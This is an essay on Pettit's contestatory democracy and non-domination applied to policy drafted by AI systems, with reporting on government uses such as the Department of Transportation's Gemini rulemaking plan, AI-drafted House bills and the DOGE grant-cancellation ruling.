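# AI-written policy under citizen challenge and veto: contestatory democracy, freedom from domination and the quality of outcomes

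## What does it mean for citizens to edit policy rather than write it?

Contestatory democracy is a theory of government in which citizens control the state by challenging its decisions as well as by electing the people who make them. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed it out of republicanism, a tradition of political thought that runs from the Roman republic to the English, American and French revolutions. Pettit describes citizens as both authors, who shape the laws mainly through elections, and editors, who review what others have written and object to it.

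Pettit had human authors in mind. If a government let AI systems draft its policy, citizens could in principle still edit it. They would write nothing, but they could object, demand reasons and get a measure struck down. Whether they would be free under this arrangement depends on how one defines freedom.

### Interference and domination

Pettit's *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* takes its example from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Nora is married to Thorvald, a banker in nineteenth-century Norway, where the law lets him decide whether she may leave the house, whom she may see and which church she may attend. But he dotes on her and lets her do as she likes.

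Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, counts three ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option (locking the front door), replacing it with a worse one (cutting Nora's allowance if she goes out) and misrepresenting it (telling her falsely that the church has closed). Thorvald does none of these, so Nora is free if freedom is the absence of interference, a view Pettit associates with Isaiah Berlin. Republicans think she is not free, because she can go out only as long as Thorvald is willing to let her. Pettit compares her to a horse that goes where it wants while its rider, still in the saddle, lets the reins hang slack.

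Nora is dominated because she does not share in controlling Thorvald's power to interfere with her, whether or not he uses it. Under the republican ideal of non-domination, nobody holds such power over you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an older standard example of domination, a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone.

Pettit reaches this view by extending Berlin's objection to Thomas Hobbes. For Hobbes, a person is unfree only if something blocks the option they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison, so freedom must require every door to be open, not just the one you happen to push. Pettit accepts this but argues that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. What you can do then depends on the doorkeeper's preferences, which Pettit finds as objectionable as its depending on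 your own. A sceptic can answer that a door nobody will ever shut is as good as a door with no keeper. Pettit concedes that there is no easy way to settle which conception of freedom is better, and recommends comparing the societies each would lead to.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Republicans accept that every law with a penalty interferes with somebody, but they object when the people living under the law have no share in controlling it. On Pettit's view, lawmakers free of democratic control would be despots even if they were wholly benevolent. A regime that issued excellent AI-written policy could therefore dominate its citizens as Thorvald dominates Nora. Pettit's definition requires another agent who holds the power. Here the obvious candidate is the operator, meaning the people or body that train, instruct and can replace the AI system, whether or not the system itself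 counts as an agent.

### Two ways to get policy wrong

Pettit's case for two forms of popular control starts from the purpose of that control. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) argues that democracy exists to make government follow public reasons, which are considerations that everyone accepts as relevant to policy and expects everyone else to accept. He sets aside the familiar view that democracy expresses the collective will of the people, partly because he doubts that millions of people can form an agent with a will of its own. Public reasons include the general prosperity of the society and the complaint that a measure will make life hard for people in rural areas, but not "This would give my group an advantage over yours." People weigh public reasons differently, so these reasons often fail to settle a question. In that case, they may support a fair procedure for settling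 it, such as a majority vote or even a lottery.

Given that aim, a government can fail in two ways. A false negative is a policy that public reasons support but nobody proposes or adopts, such as a cheap screening programme that the health ministry never thinks of. A false positive is a policy the government adopts without the support of public reasons, such as a subsidy that an industry has talked officials into.

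Pettit relies on elections to guard against the first kind of failure. Candidates who want votes have a motive to search for policies that public reasons support, since these should be popular. Once they are in office, the prospect of re-election, the opposition and public opinion push them to carry those policies out. He grants that campaign money and lobbying routinely distort this competition. Elections do much less to prevent false positives and can even produce them. A majority may vote its own interest into law, or insiders may insert theirs without voters noticing. The remedy has to be open to people who have just lost a vote, so it cannot be another vote that the same majority would win. Individuals and groups must be able to challenge a decision before someone impartial, with some prospect of success.

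*Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) is the source of the authorial and editorial labels. It describes the people as acting collectively when they author and separately when they edit, and compares the whole process to "generate and test", the pattern by which mutation produces variants and the environment weeds them out.

In practice, protest can also supply policies that elections have missed. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh on Victorian Britain, where the state improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships after cycles of publicised abuse and popular outrage. On MacDonagh's account, governments acted because they were afraid of seeming unresponsive, not because voters had elected reformers. But this protest depended on there being a scandal to report, and many missing policies never cause one.

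If an AI system writes the proposals and citizens keep only editorial powers, they are fairly well placed to guard against false positives but badly placed to guard against false negatives, because they can reject any proposal but cannot adopt one that was never written.

One might reply that the people should then do the writing themselves, by referendum. Pettit has an argument against this which bears directly on vetoes as well. Editing by argument presupposes an author whose decisions hang together, because otherwise there is no reasoning to find fault with. And a series of popular votes may not hang together even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Put his abstract example into policy terms, with three voters and three questions:

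| Voter | Should the city build a hospital? | If it builds one, must it raise the local tax? | Should it raise the local tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's views are consistent, but a majority wants the hospital, a majority agrees that it requires the tax, and a majority rejects the tax. Christian List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure can guarantee a consistent result if it works for every pattern of individual judgments and treats all voters and all issues even-handedly. A legislature or governing party can notice the inconsistency and reconsider its decisions, but an electorate of millions mostly cannot. Pettit therefore wants representatives to write the laws, with only occasional referendums.

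An AI drafter might do well by this standard, since one system can check a whole programme for consistency before anyone sees it. The popular veto does less well, because citizens can accept the hospital and then veto the tax, which produces the same contradiction.

### The newspaper editor

Pettit uses the example of a newspaper to show how much control an editor can have without writing anything. He finds three forms of control at the newspaper and argues that citizens can have all three over government.

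The editor has virtual control over every article printed unchanged. The editor could have stopped it, and so shares responsibility for it with the author. Similarly, if a city's AI drafter proposes new parking charges, and residents look them over and let them take effect without objecting, the residents have exercised virtual control. In *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024), Pettit calls this "standby" control and rates it as more important than active control.

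Under inhibitory control, authors cut what they expect the editor to reject. If farmers fought the last proposal on water pricing, the operator may tell the drafter to leave a charge on private wells out of the next one, even though the farmers have done nothing this time.

In interventional control, the visible form, the editor rejects, changes or negotiates over a piece. For example, disabled claimants might challenge a rule that everyone must renew a benefit in person, and a tribunal might send the rule back.

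According to Pettit, only intervention involves direct causal influence. The other two require that the government would have acted differently if people's views had been different. One may doubt that this is all inhibition involves, since officials' fear of a protest surely has some causal effect. Silence about the parking charges amounts to control only if residents would have noticed charges they disliked and objecting would have had some effect. If nobody read the schedule, the same silence doesn't amount to control, though the two cases look alike from outside.

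The threat of challenge also works differently when a machine writes the policy. It restrains ministers because they dislike losing in court. An AI drafter need not share that dislike, though its operator may, and the operator can train it on past challenges so that its proposals avoid new ones. This would give citizens influence over drafts they never see, but it could equally produce proposals that go unchallenged because the burden falls on people who rarely complain.

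Newspapers also spare their editors work by issuing guidelines to authors and asking for consultation in advance. Pettit compares these practices to constitutional limits on government and duties to consult before deciding. He calls this forestalling contestation, as opposed to facilitating it. An AI drafter's closest equivalent to the guidelines is its operator's standing instructions, and citizens who could revise those would shape every later proposal. Their editing would then be hard to distinguish from writing. Pettit accepts that editors who negotiate over a text often end up looking like co-authors, but he thinks the distinction survives because the two roles still guard against different mistakes.

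Comparing citizens to newspaper editors overstates their control over policy. An editor is one person who is paid to read everything and must approve the paper before it prints. Citizens are many and busy, and in some systems a measure goes ahead unless they act.

### A model regime

The idea of separating the power to propose laws from the power to reject them is old. In republican Rome, as Pettit recounts, only magistrates could propose laws, citizens accepted or rejected them in assemblies, and the tribunes of the plebs held a veto. The seventeenth-century English republican James Harrington wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. A modern version in which an AI system makes the proposals might work as follows.

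1. The drafter, an AI system acting on its operator's instructions, publishes a proposal together with the reasons for it.
2. A consultation period follows, in which anyone may comment and the operator may have the proposal revised.
3. The measure takes effect on a stated date unless someone challenges it. No elected chamber has to vote for it.
4. Review bodies (courts, tribunals, ombudsmen or citizen panels) hear challenges and can act on them.
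5. If enough citizens sign a demand, the measure goes to a popular veto, a vote that can strike it down before or after it takes effect.

If a measure falls, the reversion point applies: the policy that holds when a proposal fails, usually the status quo.

Several features of the system correspond to what Pettit thinks citizens need to edit policy by argument. Challengers need shared public reasons to appeal to, so the drafter has to give its reasons in those terms. They need to know what the government is doing and on what grounds, so the reasons go on record. They also need adjudicators whom people on different sides trust, so the review bodies must be independent of the operator. These conditions are necessary for any challenge, but Pettit's full test of popular control requires more.

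The model departs from Pettit's at the third step. In his scheme, contestation supplements elections, and citizens edit laws that come from representatives they chose. When AI writes the policy, citizens' control has to come mostly from editing, although Pettit has also defended a large role for unelected bodies.

The five steps do not specify who can change them. An operator who could double the number of signatures required, or shorten the consultation to a weekend, would have power over the veto. Pettit wants citizens to control the framework of government as well as its conduct, and suggests citizen-initiated referendums, protected from lobbies, as one way to do this.

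### How strong are the editorial powers?

Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, lists protest through "the media, the courts or the streets" side by side, but the powers available to an editor differ a great deal in strength. One way to rank them is to ask how much the drafter and operator could still get if they had no interest in what citizens want. From weakest to strongest:

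| Power | What citizens, or a body acting for them, can do | What the drafter and operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Put objections on record | Ignore them |
| Demand reasons | Make the operator publish grounds and answer objections | Keep the measure and defend it better |
| Suspend | Halt the measure while somebody examines it | Wait, then proceed |
| Strike down | Cancel the measure, so that the reversion point applies | Propose a slightly different version |
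| Amend | Put a changed text into force | Choose the subject and the first text |
| Replace the drafter | Retrain or remove the system, or dismiss its operator | Very little, until a successor starts work |

The popular veto is a form of striking down. Citizens can use it to reject a measure but not to put a better one in its place, so the drafter still decides what comes next. Amendment is the first power on the list that lets citizens add something to a policy, and replacement is the only one that lets them introduce a proposal nobody has written yet. If a drafter keeps overlooking good policies, citizens cannot compel one with any of the four weaker powers. But replacement is of little use to someone who objects to a single clause.

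The order also leaves out how hard each power is to use. Replacing the drafter might take a national vote, while any one person may be entitled to demand reasons. A weak power that citizens use daily can plausibly give them more control than a strong one that is too hard to use. The steps between the powers are also uneven. Suspending a measure until the problem it addressed has passed has practically the same effect as striking it down.

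### Two questions

The first of two questions about any version of this regime is whether it leaves citizens free from domination. For that, a power of challenge would have to give citizens a share of control over what the operator can impose, not just make the operator considerate. Pettit's tough-luck test is a rough check of whether the losers can see a decision as bad luck under a system they control equally with others, or have reason to resent it as another's will imposed on them.

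Citizen editing can raise or lower the quality of policy, where quality means fit with public reasons. A challenge may remove a false positive, which is a measure that public reasons did not support. It may also create a false negative by blocking or delaying a measure that they did support. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Fit with public reasons is not quite the same as good results in health or income, although people generally count such results among their public reasons.

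Freedom from domination and good policy don't always go together. A drafter that nobody could challenge might produce better policy than any parliament and still dominate everyone, while a people with a strong veto might be free and badly governed. Pettit's 2002 and 2004 papers connect the two by defending popular control as the only kind of control that can be expected to keep government guided by public reasons. A drafter that reliably followed public reasons without oversight would undercut that defence. The complaint about Thorvald would still hold, because he could treat Nora perfectly and still have the power to stop doing so.

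## How much policy do AI systems draft today, and who can change the draft?

No government is known to run anything like the model regime. As of October 2026, officials and their staff use AI to draft text, which a person or an assembly must then adopt. In 2023, California congressman Ted Lieu presented a resolution written with ChatGPT as a novelty. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, describes the practice as increasingly common and says that no regulation limits it or requires a human to draft legislative text. Officials often don't say when they have used AI, so much of the evidence comes from announcements and anonymous accounts.

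### The Department of Transportation's plan

The most detailed plan comes from the US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica reported it in January 2026, based on departmental records and interviews with six staffers. In December 2025, the department had shown more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could draft a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a rule it intends to make. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting that Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to notes of that meeting, he wanted rules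 that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

In the demonstration, Gemini produced something resembling a notice, but one staffer recalled that it lacked the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part with legal force. It is much less clear what the department has done since. Another staffer, speaking anonymously, told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was then unpublished. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a federal effort, but two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing.

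Later reporting mainly confirms more modest uses. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of August 2026, which found that several agencies, including the Department of Transportation, were using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage public comments. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says that agencies use AI in some rulemakings, but lists drafting regulations among the things they "could, theoretically" do.

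### Errors and repairs in the US House

Congressional aides are already drafting with AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) spoke to a Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, and to another aide who won't use a chatbot for anything in her boss's name. Four staffers involved in drafting told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*). Outside groups also send in text they produced with Claude or ChatGPT.

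Much of this text reaches the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers turn members' proposals into bills. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists the errors these lawyers describe. Drafts cite earlier statutes incorrectly, and some define "state" as the 50 states only, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, says AI will miss whether a sum should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Such a mistake can change who benefits, because a family that owes no income tax gains nothing from a deduction but could gain a good deal from a grant.

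The best-known claim is that the office spends longer repairing AI drafts than it would writing bills from scratch. This appears to come from one anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology, and the outlets repeating it all draw on the same Politico story. It may well be true, but nobody seems to have timed the work.

The office is under strain, but its workload figures don't show how much of that strain AI caused. Requests for legislation rose 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’*. Stan reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023–24), nearly three times the number that members introduced. It has 59% more attorneys than in the 116th Congress, but their average experience has fallen by 22% and most have served less than a decade. Experienced attorneys, who are best placed to catch subtle errors, are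 therefore becoming scarcer as the volume of text grows.

A fair test would compare AI drafts with the drafts they replace. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI checker that flagged a flaw letting online casinos avoid tax, at a cost of about €2 million a month. Complaints about busy aides using general chatbots are also weak evidence of how a system built for drafting would perform. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a proposal would change existing law. According to Engadget, it returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs, whereas a chatbot may guess.

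### Text before policy

Even a draft without errors can settle questions that nobody meant to leave to the drafter. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, wrote a statute only after members of Congress had discussed the proposal as a concept and he had then questioned their staff about its consequences and the alternatives. By then, somebody had decided whether the measure should be a credit or a deduction and could explain why.

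A chatbot can supply the whole text before anyone has had that conversation. Engadget reports that some staffers now know less about their own bills because drafting no longer forces them to learn the issue. The member has chosen the goal but may never have noticed the choices in the wording. If so, much of the control over the text has passed to the drafter by default. AI isn't the only cause, since TaxProf Blog traces the decline of the older process to the 1990s and before. The blog also suggests that using AI in a back-and-forth with experts might restore some of what Congress has lost.

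AI can also influence which policies people propose. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told McQue that she used language models to compare how states protect the data they hold. This led her to a Californian law, then to a conversation with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and finally to a bill of her own. Without that search, she might never have proposed it. Calo, however, worries that models trained on existing laws will make new laws more like past ones. Both could be right, since a model may be good at finding policies that other states have tried but bad at suggesting new ones.

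### Virginia, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates

In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use a tool from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year. McQue reports that the aim was to cut regulation by a third, and that the tool scans existing regulations and guidance for text to streamline. Vulcan says its platform can also generate proposed regulatory text. The order does not show how many regulations have changed because of the tool.

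New Zealand's trial was far smaller. In 2025 its Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether AI could write first drafts of explanatory notes, which describe what each clause of a bill does. Stokel-Walker notes that the office tied the test to concerns about over-reliance and control of its data. The notes are not law, but a misleading one could misinform the people deciding whether to object to a bill.

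The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious programme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, but that forecast does not show that AI has drafted any law now in force. If the system does suggest amendments from its own analysis of the data, it will be choosing what to amend as well as how to word it, which would make it more like the model regime's drafter than the other cases are.

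### Who can change the text?

| Case and status | Who chooses the goal? | Who writes the text? | Who edits it? | Who signs it? | What can an outsider challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation: plan, with one AI-drafted rule reported | Congress and the department's leaders | Gemini, for 80–90% of the work under the plan | Department staff, then White House reviewers | The department or one of its agencies | The proposal, by comment; the final rule, in court |
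| US House: in use, extent unknown | A member, often with outside groups | Aides or outside groups using chatbots | Legislative counsel, committees and both chambers | Both chambers pass it and the president signs | The bill, by lobbying; the law, in court on constitutional grounds |
| Virginia: ordered in 2025, results unclear | The governor | Agencies, with a tool that marks text to cut | Agency staff | The agency or board responsible | A changed regulation, by comment or in court |
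| New Zealand: trial in 2025 | Ministers | Government drafters write the bill; AI drafted trial notes | Government drafters and Parliament | Parliament passes the bill and the governor-general assents | The bill, before a committee; courts cannot strike down the Act |
| United Arab Emirates: announced in 2025 | The cabinet | Officials, with AI suggesting text | Officials and an advisory assembly | The president, once the rulers ratify it | Little directly; a court can refer a law for constitutional review |
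| Model regime | The operator | The drafter | The operator, after consultation, and review bodies | Nobody: it takes effect unless someone challenges it | Any measure, before a review body or by popular veto |

In all five real cases, unlike in the model regime, somebody has to adopt the text. None of the AI programmes includes a popular veto or lets citizens revise the AI's instructions. The United Arab Emirates plans one of the widest roles for AI and gives outsiders the least power to object, so better drafting technology does not necessarily bring more power to change the draft.

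A required signature makes some official answerable for the text but doesn't guarantee that the official has read it closely. One employee who watched the Transportation demonstration concluded that the staff's future job would be "to proofread this machine product". The department also has fewer people to do that job, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office. If an official signs whatever the system produces, the public has roughly the same drafter as in the model regime but no popular veto.

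The plan also weakens the preamble, the part of a rule that challengers most need because it is where an agency explains and defends the rule. The presenter reportedly described most of what goes into the preambles of the department's regulatory documents as "word salad" that Gemini could produce. If officials decide on a rule and then have Gemini write plausible reasons for it, a challenger may refute all of them without addressing the officials' actual reasons.

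### Why disclosure matters to a challenger

Readers usually can't tell from a finished text whether AI wrote it. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna posted apparent evidence online that a staffer had drafted legislation with Claude. According to Gizmodo, she then seemed to confirm in a post that Claude was used to edit a bill, but deleted that post and wrote that the chatbot had only produced a summary. *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that attorneys had struggled to learn why, how and when federal environmental agencies were using AI.

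A bad rule is arguably just as bad whoever wrote it, and US courts can already set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the agency reasoned badly or ignored something important. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) advises advocates to check new transportation rules for these faults, which they can do without knowing who wrote the rules.

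But some objections depend on knowing whether and how an agency used AI. Ascher argues that an agency which merely proofreads a model's output may fail in its duties to weigh the relevant factors and consider the public's comments. This argument would apply even to a rule with no visible mistakes, but a challenger needs evidence of how the agency worked to make it. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, says that agencies have long had to explain the assumptions behind any mathematical model they rely on, and argues that the same duty covers AI. People can demand that explanation only if they know the agency used an AI system.

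Contractors make this harder. Another post on Notice & Comment discusses SweetREX, an AI system that the US housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used in regulatory work. The government did not develop it entirely in-house. According to the post, rulemaking law calls for openness, but government purchasing rules favour quick commercial deals that often lack a thorough transparency audit.

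A label saying "AI helped to write this" would be of limited use, and of almost none once every document carried one. A challenger would learn much more from the operator's instructions, the first draft and a record of what officials changed. These would show whether the operator asked for a rule that served the public or for a defence of one already chosen, and whether anybody edited the result.

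The closest court ruling shows how such records can be used. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE adopted all the answers as its basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because it explored an event that affected Black civil rights.

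The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026 because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Ascher reports that she found violations of free speech and equal protection, while Techdirt (2026) describes the cuts as failing the arbitrary-and-capricious test. In both accounts, the judge held the government responsible for ChatGPT's output, and the prompt helped to prove the government's intent.

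However, the case concerned grants, and the officials had barely edited anything. No court seems to have ruled yet on a regulation that AI drafted, and in February 2026 Ascher called the argument against rubber-stamping such a rule reasonable but untested. The grant-holders in the humanities case also knew they had lost their money, and the exchange with ChatGPT came out in the litigation that followed. People who lose out because a rule's definition omits them may never realize they have reason to sue, and so may never see the prompt.

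## When does a power to challenge prevent domination?

Citizens can have formal powers to challenge policy, such as a right to sue, and still be at the mercy of whoever makes it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) sets out how much control citizens need to avoid this.

Legitimacy, in Pettit's sense, is the moral justification for the way a state uses its monopoly of power over its citizens. It is separate from justice, since a legitimate state can pass unjust laws and an illegitimate one can run a fairly just society. Legitimacy limits what challengers may do after they lose. Citizens of a legitimate state ought to oppose its laws only within the system, which includes the courts, elections, street protest and civil disobedience. If the state is illegitimate, they may try to replace the regime, provided the consequences are acceptable.

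### Good results and good rulers

Pettit denies that a state is legitimate just because it does its citizens enough good, since a benevolent despot would then be legitimate. He cites the British Parliament, which repealed the Stamp Act in 1766 after American complaints but also passed the Declaratory Act, claiming "full power and authority" to make laws for the colonies. The colonists got the policy they wanted but were still angry, because Parliament could impose another tax whenever it liked. An operator that drops an unpopular measure but keeps an unchecked power to reissue it is in much the same position as that Parliament.

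Pettit extends the objection to less obvious benefits, such as reliable judgement about facts and values. On this view, no amount of evidence that AI-written policy works well could make the regime legitimate. He thinks a state under shared popular control would almost certainly deliver some benefits, but those benefits would not justify its power.

Others base legitimacy on merit. The political theorist Daniel Bell defends an idealised version of China's system, in which officials rise by proving their expertise and virtue. Virtue is more dependable than benevolence, because a benevolent despot may be kind only to win historians' praise, while a virtuous one would be kind anyway. But virtuous people can still become corrupt or have a weak moment, and citizens would keep their liberties only as long as neither happened. Pettit concedes that his argument would fail against rulers who could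 not lose their virtue, but he considers such rulers a fantasy and also dismisses rule by a robot.

A defender of merit could rightly reply that courts and voters can fail too, but when power is divided, one failure won't necessarily deprive people of their liberties. If a judge takes a bribe, for example, the losing side can appeal.

### Consent and collective command

Pettit concludes that legitimacy depends on whose will the state imposes. Citizens' consent is not an adequate basis for it. If every law needed everyone's consent, each person would have a veto, which is unworkable in a real state. Consenting once to the whole system is not enough either, because people can consent to having a master. In ancient Rome, for example, a foreigner might agree to become a slave in return for being taken to live in the city. For the same reason, a referendum that adopted the model regime would not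 by itself keep the operator from dominating the people who had voted for it.

Being able to leave also does little to protect citizens from domination, because no other country has to admit them, and the countries that would may be just as bad.

Rousseau's answer was that the people should form a general will and command the state to carry it out. Pettit objects that some citizens will always disagree with the majority, so the state would impose on them a will they don't share. Rousseau held that, under the right conditions, people who lose a vote were simply mistaken about the general will, but they will often have good reason to think the majority voted for its own interests. A popular veto has the same weakness, because when most people reject a measure, their decision does not become the will of those who needed it.

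Pettit himself answers that citizens should share equally in controlling the state. They need not agree to each decision or issue commands, but together they must constrain how the state uses its power.

### The passport

Suppose you keep taking impulsive weekend trips abroad that you can't afford, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. One Friday you beg for it and the friend refuses. The friend has interfered with your choice but doesn't dominate you, because they are acting on your terms.

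Pettit uses this example to show that interference you control leaves you free, and then considers three ways the state differs.

Unlike the friend you asked to hold the passport, the state rules you without being asked. Pettit replies that the division of the world into states is a legacy of history and not anyone's act of domination, so you can object only to the terms on which your state rules. This reply is weaker for the model regime because, although living under some state may be unavoidable, somebody would have to choose to let an AI system write its policy. Citizens would therefore need control over whether to keep the arrangement, as well as over the policy it produces.

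Unlike the friend, who has power over you alone, the state has power over millions, so a constraint that protects you might harm your neighbours. Pettit thinks you can't reasonably complain about this, because demanding special terms for yourself would mean seeking the kind of power over others that you don't want the state to have over you.

Finally, you made the rule about a week's notice yourself, whereas citizens will never agree unanimously on rules for the state. As a substitute for agreement, Pettit proposes a system of influence to which everyone has equal access, and which produces constraints that anyone willing to live on equal terms with others is ready to accept. Most of the difficulties with his theory come from this substitute.

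### What kind of influence?

Control requires direction as well as influence. In Pettit's example, a man who waves his arms at a junction influences the traffic by causing chaos, but a police officer who waves hers controls it, because her signals direct it. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that people control the state only if their influence is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and pushes government in a direction they find acceptable.

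Influence is individualized if each citizen has an equal share in it, rather than the people having it only as a group. Pettit relies on individual contestation for this, since one person can bring a challenge without first winning over a majority. Influence is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. Laws alone can't guarantee that, so Pettit also counts on citizens being willing to resist when a government ignores them.

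Influence is efficacious if it constrains government tightly enough to rule out domination. It can be weakened by private lobbies and by electoral pressures, such as those on politicians who draw the boundaries of their own districts. Pettit would have an independent body draw them instead. He calls a direction acceptable if people are actually disposed to accept it, whether or not they ought to.

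In his earlier book *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that contestation requires a basis, a voice and a forum. The basis is a decision made by weighing reasons. If the decision came from two parties trading favours, a challenger has no reasoning to dispute. The voice is a channel through which people from every part of society can object, and the forum is a body that gives their objections a proper hearing.

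A drafter could always give good public reasons and still fail to meet these conditions. Pettit imagines a ruling committee that considers only policies that fit the standards its community accepts, and defends each choice in terms that everyone regards as relevant. He says that it still dominates the citizens, because nothing forces it to behave this way. To stop dominating them, it would have to face elections, audits, courts and protests, and everyone would need equal access to the system that disciplines it.

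Equal treatment isn't enough to prevent domination either. In the draft paper *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes a state's power to pen people inside its borders, its power to single individuals out, and its discretion over which general laws to impose on everybody. Even if a constitution forbade the first two powers, the state could still dominate all its citizens equally through its choice of laws. Contestation and elections are meant to restrain that discretion.

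### Tough luck

Any system of control leaves officials some discretion, and Pettit uses the tough-luck test to decide how much is too much. His 2019 version starts from the resentment people naturally feel when another agent uses power against them. Suppose a zoning decision lowers the value of your house. If the state doesn't dominate you, you have no more reason to resent the decision than a hailstorm that damaged your roof.

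In his 2025 restatement, Pettit adds that for this attitude to be justified, the system of control has to force the government to register and balance rival claims in every decision, including the claims of the people who lose. This standard is hard to meet where measures take effect unless someone objects, because nothing guarantees that the drafter will register a claim nobody has made.

The test in the 2026 draft is what would have happened without hostility. If the government builds a prison next to your home, the decision may pass even if some officials wanted to hurt your neighbourhood, provided the proper operation of the system would have put the prison there anyway. The test depends on whether you have good reason to think so, not on whether you feel resentful. You may also keep campaigning to reverse the decision.

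A decision can fail this version even if its published reasons are true. Suppose three sites are equally suitable and the operator picks the one in a district it dislikes. A review body might find nothing wrong with the published reasons, but the operator chose out of hostility. One can only guess what a minister would have done without a grudge, but a review body could remove the hostile instruction and run an AI drafter again, many times if its answers vary. This would work only if the body could see the instructions and the operator had left the choice of site to the drafter.

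The test does not measure control independently, because losers have reason to call a decision bad luck only if the system constrains officials tightly enough, which is what the test is meant to establish. It is more useful for finding failures, since applying it means considering what particular losers could reasonably believe.

### Acceptable to whom?

Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, argues that Pettit promises a form of control under which policy takes a direction everyone is disposed to accept, but describes a democracy that only keeps policy within the norms everyone shares. A policy can respect all of those norms and still be unacceptable to every citizen.

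Ingham's example has two citizens and three options. Suppose a city could fill places at a popular school by taking the nearest children first, by lottery or by auction. The operator likes the auction best and the lottery least. Ana and Ben both believe that nobody should pay for a place, which rules out the auction, so the operator takes the nearest children first. Ben dislikes this because he also believes that every child should have an equal chance.

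Then Ben changes his mind. He decides that local children must come first and no longer objects to payment as such, so he now approves of the current policy. But because he no longer shares Ana's norm against payment, the operator is free to replace that policy with an auction. Both of them reject the auction, Ana because parents pay and Ben because local children may lose out.

A rule against such perverse shifts would let government move from one policy to another only if some citizen had gained a reason to prefer the new policy or lost a reason to prefer the old one. Ingham proves that, with at least three options, a government that follows this rule and always respects universally shared norms must have a dictator, meaning one citizen whose norms it never violates, whatever everyone else thinks. The result follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that voting rules are open to manipulation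 unless they make one voter a dictator or leave fewer than three possible outcomes. Ingham does not treat his theorem as a refutation of Pettit. He would rather drop the rule against perverse shifts, and suggests that taking account of how strongly people hold their views might help.

The example still poses a problem for the model regime. A review body that strikes down only policies that breach shared norms would let the auction through, because Ana and Ben have no common reason against it. A popular veto would stop it, since voters can vote no for different reasons. So the veto can protect people in a case where arguing before a tribunal would not.

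### Our control and my control

The most serious dispute about Pettit's theory is over what joint control does for any one person. You alone set the terms on which a friend holds your passport. In a country of millions, your vote or protest will almost never change what the government does, so citizens together control the state's power over you, but you do not control it yourself. Estlund (2014), reviewing Pettit's *On the People's Terms*, calls this the problem of the wrong controller. He also doubts that it helps to say nobody is to blame for the existence of states. If gangs ran every town, you would have to live under one of them and no single gang would be to blame for that, but this would not justify any gang's power over you.

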